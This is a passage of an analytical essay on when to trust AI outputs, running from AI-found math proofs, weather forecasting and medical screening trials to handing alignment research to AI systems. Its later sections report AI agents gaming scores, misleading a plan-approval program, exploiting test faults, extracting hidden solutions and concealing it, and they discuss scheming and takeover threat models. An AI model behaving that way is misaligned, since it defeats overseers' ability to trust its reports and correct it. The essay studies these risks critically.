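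The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that figure includes only the errors people found in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

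Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This matters a great deal for judging the unformalised proofs, but not the formalised ones, which are valid however many other attempts failed. If, for example, the model failed on 5,000 problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for one in 50 of them, 100 of the 722 papers would be false, or about 14%. OpenAI has published statistics on how many problems it attempted, but outsiders would need the problems themselves to look for a pattern in the failures.

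Reading the papers is a slow way to find out which are wrong. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that those he read cited other mathematicians better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol about a high-profile result, and the model's answer was that the result was "a serious hallucination". That answer can't settle the matter, because language models can make mistakes in judging proofs as well as in writing them. A proof checked in Lean would settle it, provided that the formal statement matches the claimed result.

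An independent group of mathematicians, which OpenAI helped set up after the Navier–Stokes dispute, has asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. OpenAI disclosed the computing power but not the model's name or the prompts, according to Tom's Hardware. The group also said that advising on the release did not mean vouching for the results.

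Later announcements suggest that OpenAI has partly accepted the mathematicians' terms. In late October it claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and disproved a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that the company had a Lean version of each proof the day after its models found it. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theories, a class of physical theories, exist as consistent mathematics. It is withholding that 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Until then, outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

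### A forecast for every day

Weather forecasters can't check a forecast in advance, but they soon find out whether it was right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has long used a computer model based on the laws of physics. Its newer Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours. It forecasts ten days ahead in 40 six-hour steps, each starting from the result of the last.

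ECMWF tested AIFS on past years left out of its training data, and from October 2023 it published experimental forecasts alongside those of its physics-based model. It made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, meaning that it runs the system around the clock and supports its users. Even at one forecast a day, the experimental period gave forecasters about 500 chances to compare the two models on the same weather, in every season. ECMWF improved AIFS during this period, so some of those comparisons involved earlier versions.

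According to ECMWF, AIFS did better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, by up to 20%. It also used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts, so that users can see the range of likely weather. It beat the physics-based equivalent on many measures, again by up to 20%, though most gains were smaller.

The first operational version did worse than the physics-based model on detail and on extremes. Its grid was about 28 kilometres, compared with nine for the physics-based model, and it tended to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones. One reason is that its developers trained it to keep squared errors low. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 100 km/h to the one it hits and leaving the other at 20 km/h. A forecaster who picks one town will be exactly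 right half the time and 80 km/h out in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 3,200. A forecast of 60 km/h for both towns is always 40 km/h out, for an average squared error of 1,600. The training therefore favours the 60 km/h forecast, even though neither town will have winds of that speed. The developers trained the version with 51 forecasts differently, so that each forecast can show a strong storm in one place or the other.

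In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model did better, and the AI models underestimated new records by more when they broke the old ones by a wider margin. A network that learns from past weather has few or no examples of such events. Good scores over 500 ordinary days are little evidence of how well a model would predict a flood that happens once in 1,000 years, so they wouldn't help Cardiff Council decide how large a spillway to build.

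ECMWF still runs both models, partly for these reasons and partly because AIFS depends on the physics-based one. Every forecast starts from a description of the current atmosphere, which ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short forecast from the physics-based model. ECMWF also used this method to reconstruct most of the past weather that AIFS was trained on. The models are poor checks on each other in one respect, because an error in the starting description can make both forecasts wrong. But if AIFS failed, forecasters could still use the physics-based forecast.

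Forecasters accepted the network based on a public record of its forecasts, scored against the best model they had, and never insisted on knowing why it predicts rain. They kept the old model running for cases in which the record provided little evidence.

### The MASAI trial

If a hospital simply introduced an AI program for cancer screening, it would wait years to learn which cancers the program had missed, and even then it could not tell whether its doctors would have missed them too. Swedish researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University avoided this problem with a randomised trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists normally read each X-ray, or to screening with an AI program.

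The program gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, the program's marks on suspicious areas. The hospitals used the program to determine how many radiologists read each image, but the radiologists decided whether to call a woman back.

In early 2025, the researchers published their results on the cancers found at screening. They had to wait longer for data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the woman's next screening. Those results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

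| | Usual screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With the program, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They called back only slightly more healthy women (1.5%, compared with 1.4%). But finding more cancers isn't always good, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers are a better test because they include tumours that screening missed and that later caused symptoms.

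The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the numbers were small, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher, and they did. The trial is therefore good evidence that hospitals can save a great deal of work without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that they will miss fewer.

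With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. Many of the other 65 may be tumours that ordinary screening would have caught at the next visit, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others may never have needed treatment. Later screening rounds should help distinguish the two groups.

The trial tested one program in one region of Sweden, and the program's maker was selling newer versions by the time the final results appeared. Doctors elsewhere who adopt a newer version have to assume that it is at least as good as the one tested. Testing it on old images wouldn't show how radiologists behave when they see its marks.

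### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The MASAI trial compared two ways of screening but didn't measure how well radiologists would do if they lost the program. A Polish study looked at the same question in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some programs mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The doctors' adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

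Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced such a program at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

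| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the program's marks become less attentive without them.

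The design can't establish this, because other things may have changed when the program arrived. The centres recorded 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age, sex and other factors missed. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one might also expect a useful program to bring detection back to at least 28.4%, but detection with AI reached 25.3%. Perhaps the program was too weak to make up for what the doctors had lost, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The gap between 25.3% and either of the other figures could also be due to chance.

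A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test both groups without it, and then keep following them to see whether any lost skill returned. The Polish study covered only a few months of AI use by doctors who had trained without it, so it can't show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start and may never acquire the skill.

### Why lost skill makes trust hard to withdraw

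Suppose the fall in unaided detection was real, and a hospital adopts a better program than the Polish one. Its doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, and with the program they find them in 32%. Two years later, an update makes the program worse and the rate drops to 25%, lower than before the hospital bought it. But if the doctors would now find adenomas in only 22% of patients without help, switching the program off would lower the rate further, at least until they recovered their skill.

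The hospital would be right to adopt the program if it raised detection above 28%, and then to keep it as long as detection stayed above 22%. Between those figures, the hospital would be keeping a program it would not have chosen to adopt. A supplier that knows this can raise its prices or put off improvements. A court can stop accepting a kind of expert evidence immediately, whatever trouble follows, but a hospital may have to retrain its staff before it can stop relying on a program.

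Doctors who have lost the skill are also less able to check the program, as Lange warned, so the hospital may learn about missed adenomas only when patients develop cancer.

One remedy is to have doctors work without the program on some days. If the program helps as much as the Polish figures with and without AI suggest, a hospital that did this one day in five would find adenomas in about six fewer patients in every 1,000. It may also not be enough to preserve doctors' skills, since the Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI when their unaided detection fell. A hospital might do better to delay the program's marks by a few seconds, so that the doctor has to look first, and to keep measuring how well its doctors do alone.

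Weather forecasters can still fall back on the physics-based model, because ECMWF runs it every day and AIFS depends on it. Running it takes money and specialists, and both would be tempting to cut if the AI forecasts kept improving. If mathematicians found a fault in Lean's kernel, they could recheck a formal proof with another program, so they could replace Lean more easily than a hospital could replace its doctors' skill. They would find it harder to replace the people who judge whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University has said that OpenAI's results upended the work of many early-career mathematicians. If fewer of them stay in the field, fewer people will be able to tell when Lean has checked the wrong theorem.

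## Whether to hand AI safety research to AI systems

Many AI companies plan to have AI systems do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. The safety researcher Josh Clymer calls this their main plan in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). Most of the work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that companies may need the help because, if AI systems speed up the building of more capable systems while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time.

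A hospital can test a diagnostic program on old cases with known answers, but safety researchers often can't tell whether a piece of research is correct. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research is "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, so a person's approval doesn't show that it is correct. They add that a conclusion can be wrong even if every piece of evidence for it is sound. For example, a researcher might report three safety tests accurately but treat them as independent when they all miss the same dangerous systems.

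Handing safety research to AI systems means trusting them to report on systems like themselves. A dam can't influence what an engineer writes about it, but an AI system that secretly wanted power would have a reason to report that systems like it were safe, or to do poor safety research on purpose. Safety researchers call this scheming. An honest system could also mislead people if its training had left it with a blind spot that its successor shared.

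People may also be unable to reverse the decision. Cardiff Council can ask for a different engineer, and a hospital can retrain its doctors. But once AI systems had built several generations of successors, perhaps nobody would understand the work well enough to resume it, and hostile systems could stop anyone from trying. It is also hard to gain experience safely beforehand. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin points out that some alignment tasks may offer no safe way to try something, see what happens and adjust. For example, it would be dangerous to test whether a very capable system would seize power by giving it the chance.

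### Partial and full deference

In 2026 the non-profit Redwood Research published *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post on how such a handover might work. It defines deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer and more capable successors, dealing with outside threats and deciding on strategy. Under full deference, people trust the systems with everything and could not stop them if they turned out to be hostile. People can also defer partially, by handing over only some tasks or keeping some protection. For example, they could keep making the strategic decisions until they had systems that were good enough at strategy.

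Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the stage when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that AI systems' alignment research is safe and good. Before that, AI systems might do this research as well as the best human experts while people still supervised them. People could supervise the research without slowing it much by reviewing it as it appeared and stepping in only when they saw a problem, but this works only for problems they can recognize.

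The systems in the Redwood post need more than technical research skill. They must also anticipate dangers, choose well with little feedback, decide when to delay more capable systems, and continue to let people correct them and shut them down. The post suggests aiming for the level of top human safety experts, although these experts disagree about basic questions. Its author thinks that experiments would settle many of the disagreements, and that poor judgement, if still within the range of reasonable experts, would mostly slow the work down. This seems to underestimate the risk of mistakes that the experts share, which are quite possible in a community that has deferred so heavily to a few of its members.

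The systems would also have to stay reliable for much longer than anyone has tested them. In the post's scenario, thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies work for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, so each does a decade or two of human work. Over that time they could drift from their original aims or talk one another into strange beliefs.

The main hope in the post is that the first systems need not be perfect, only good enough to improve their own alignment and judgement and build successors that deserve more trust. The post calls this range of adequate starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". To see why the improvement matters, suppose the first handover from one generation of systems to the next has a 5% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of getting through ten handovers without disaster is about 60% if every handover is equally risky, and about 90% if each generation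 halves the risk.

This hope is in some tension with the model of accuracy, values and reach, in which delegating every decision required nearly perfect alignment. The model leaves out the post's expectation that the systems will repair their own faults. A system could repair a weakness in forecasting that it knew about and wanted to fix, but it might not notice that its idea of what people want is slightly wrong, and it could pass that idea on.

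The author is "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how good the first systems must be to fall within it. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers, the author tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%. That estimate assumes a good start and is little guide to how likely one is. The post mostly sets aside scheming and other problems that would make tests of behaviour very misleading, though the author acknowledges that scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

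If a company has to defer to AI systems, the author thinks it should use ones only slightly more capable than the job requires, because these are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. More capable systems might work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but this would save little time if people still needed months to prepare the handover. This plan could fail if deference requires systems that learn as efficiently as top experts, since such systems could learn from much more data and might soon become far more capable than people. The author doubts that deference requires such efficient learning, but isn't sure.

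Testing the systems would also be difficult. A company could give them a trial project a fifth as long as the real one, but people might need many months or even years to check the result. The author expects behavioural tests to be useful but not to provide much assurance, and thinks that doing all this within a few months would probably be a mess. The post therefore recommends rushing to defer to AI systems only if people can't get more time, and says that more time would be much better.

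### Judging the research or the researcher

People can evaluate research by its output, such as a paper or a proof, or by the process that produced it, which includes the AI system and its training. Carlsmith draws this distinction and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Mathematicians who check proofs with Lean are judging the output, while a patient who trusts a surgeon's training is judging the process.

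People can learn more from the output on some questions than on others. The table applies Carlsmith's three broad kinds of research to AI safety.

| Kind of research | A possible safety question | How well people can judge the output |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Which training makes a model lie less often on a fixed test? | Very well, if the test measures the right thing |
| Normal science | Does a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer? | Fairly well, through more experiments |
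| Conceptual research | Would a system that behaves well now still do so if it no longer needed people? | Poorly, since they mostly have to think it through |

For conceptual questions, people have to rely more on the process. They can watch how a system behaves on questions whose answers they can check, then study whether it behaves the same way on questions they can't. This fails if the system can tell the two kinds of question apart and has a reason to treat them differently.

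Carlsmith would start by automating the experimental work. The automated researchers could then develop better ways to judge the rest, including AI assistants that help people find flaws in research. He is unsure how much such assistants can help, and doubts that they could help ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research. He also expects some help from companies that want to automate other kinds of work, because they will face similar difficulties. But their solutions could come too late if AI systems become dangerous first.

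Starting with experiments makes sense, but it doesn't postpone all the conceptual work. Somebody still has to judge what an experiment implies about a more capable system, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies this kind of judgement as a source of undetected errors.

### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people know enough to commission safety research from AI systems. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he illustrates the problem with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

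Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI system to solve alignment would be in the client's position. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model answers by predicting what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. Researchers look inside the model, find no attempt to deceive, and their boss decides to trust the answer. The answer isn't a lie, but it is worthless because the model never assessed the plan.

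Wentworth expects at least 30% of people who want to outsource alignment to see through this example, and expects the real mistakes to be subtler. The usual approach of fixing problems as they arise won't help a client who can't recognize them. He therefore advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding makes them better clients.

In a review published with the essay, the reviewer replies that checking an idea is easier than inventing one. If this were generally false, the reviewer argues, someone who solved alignment could not convince anybody, and good ideas would have no advantage over bad ones. The reviewer adds that developers could train a system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but accepts that people would struggle to know whether this training still worked on alignment research, and that a reckless company might follow its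 own system's reckless advice. The reviewer sees some promise in outsourcing the research to AI if people take one step at a time and have strong protection against deception, which they don't yet know how to build.

The reply shows that a client can know less than the expert, as every client does, but not that checking stays reliable when developers train the expert to win approval. Suppose that 20 in every 100 papers contain a serious mistake, and that a reviewer catches three quarters of the bad papers and accepts all the good ones. She accepts 85 papers, of which five, or 6%, are wrong. If training then makes the mistakes harder to spot, so that she catches only a quarter of the bad papers, she accepts 95, of which 15, or 16%, are wrong. Because she now rejects five papers instead of 15, the system seems to her to have improved.

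### Clymer's training for truth-seeking

Clymer answers that people can teach a system to look for the truth without knowing the truth themselves. Developers would give AI agents research questions and reward them for good habits, such as responding sensibly to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which graders have few fixed opinions, such as how student loans affect university enrolment rather than whether to legalise guns. They would also train several agents in slightly different ways and have them debate important decisions.

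To test whether this had worked, developers could keep everything published after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents predicted later events better than people or rediscovered major results. Clymer thinks a developer should defer if the agents reach better conclusions than people would have without them, even if the agents' advice is imperfect.

As Clymer acknowledges, the proposal makes the strong assumption that the agents are not badly misaligned at the start and will not become so as their research becomes too hard for people to grade. Otherwise, training could go wrong unnoticed, because an agent that aims to find the truth and one that aims to impress its graders may give the same answers during training and different ones later. Developers would have to rule out the second kind of agent by other means, so some of the hardest safety research would have to come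 before the handover.

Clymer suggests that agents could watch one another for signs that their goals are drifting. One critic replied in the comments that an agent can be neither honest nor a schemer, with goals that are unsettled or depend on its surroundings, and that a group of such agents would not necessarily correct itself. Clymer responded that human institutions are also messy and often improve over time. But people know much less about how AI systems might change their minds than about how other people do. Agents with nearly the same training may also share the errors they are supposed to catch.

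Another commenter noted that AI systems can speed up safety research even if people don't fully defer to them. Systems that did week-long programming tasks but had no interesting ideas might make the work five to ten times faster. The critic doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work. If people still had to do a fifth of it themselves, it could go at most five times faster, even if AI systems did the rest instantly.

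### Automated research on ten alignment failures

The strongest evidence so far concerns failures that researchers can already measure. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to retrain small models. The retraining was meant to make the models less prone to one of ten failures, such as deception, revealing private information, or agreeing with a user who is wrong.

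Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, shared results and tried again. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% would score one half, because it closed half the gap to 100%. They combined the scores from three to five tests so that the total was zero if any one test showed no improvement, which prevented an agent from succeeding by concentrating on an easy test.

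For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents only reduced the failures. In two runs on the tendency to agree with users, for example, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

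The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts, compared with around four human ideas per failure. If every method were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about three points, the best of 150 attempts would typically score about eight points above average, and the best of four about three points above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their results are better evidence that the agents' methods work than that the agents are better researchers.

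In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to the situation in the Redwood post, where AI systems align more capable successors. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit.

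Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the flagged methods became a main result. But Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also confirmed which attempts counted as cheating. The reviewing copy may have classed some tricks as acceptable, just as the agent had, so the true rate could be higher.

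### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

The same model did much worse when it had to decide what good research would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how language models take on different personas and how well people can control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that the data had changed in kind. An agent running on Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the model and additional computing power. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper.

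The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents handled the engineering without help, except with one software fault, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. In the other project, the agent concluded from a few failed methods that no method of that kind could work. An agent that reasoned this way about safety might try a few ways of finding hidden goals, find none, and conclude that none existed.

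The agents also made poor use of good criticism. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. This complicates the reply to Wentworth, because recognising bad work did not help the agents produce good work. The rejections also don't show that AI reviewers can judge research, since they might have rejected good papers too.

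Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the people who ran the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes and spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

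### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Clymer and the Redwood post both rely on tests to show when a system deserves trust, but good test results are hard to interpret if the system cheats. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it scored attempts to cheat.

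| Attempts to cheat | Estimated length of task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts to cheat doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows a person weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

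The highest figure suggests that a client who couldn't recognise cheating, such as Wentworth's, might think the model could do weeks of work.

A model's good conduct on one kind of task is also weak evidence of how it will behave on another. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the research question for Kirgis and colleagues, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. A model may behave differently when it can raise its score by exploiting a fault, and safety research will include both kinds of task.

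### Which conditions the systems have met

The Anthropic experiment meets one condition for deference fairly well. For failures that had established tests, the agents quickly found methods that worked on new tests and larger models, at about $4 an hour per agent. But people least need to defer on these failures, because they can run the tests themselves. They defer only if they assume that the improvement will last in situations no test covers, and Chen and colleagues did not examine whether it survives extensive further training on other tasks.

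The evidence so far counts against deferring to AI systems on open-ended research. But it comes from two questions and from models that companies have been replacing every few months, so better systems could soon change that conclusion. Researchers could repeat the test with new unpublished papers, and the Redwood post suggests using safety organisations' unpublished conceptual work in a similar way.

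The agents' honesty on work that nobody can check remains untested, since researchers found the cheating in these studies by inspecting what the agents had done. Their reliability over long periods is also untested. The longest Anthropic run lasted a week, while the Redwood post discusses a decade or two of work. The basin of good deference also requires that a model made safer by AI agents be better at aligning the next one, and Chen and colleagues did not test this.

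Nobody has tested an irreversible handover either, and a trial that people can stop can't fully reproduce one. In all these studies, people chose the questions, kept the final tests out of the agents' hands and could discard the results. A company that hands over the search for training methods can still do all three. If it also lets the systems decide which failures to look for and when a successor is safe, it will have no independent test for deciding whether to take the work back.
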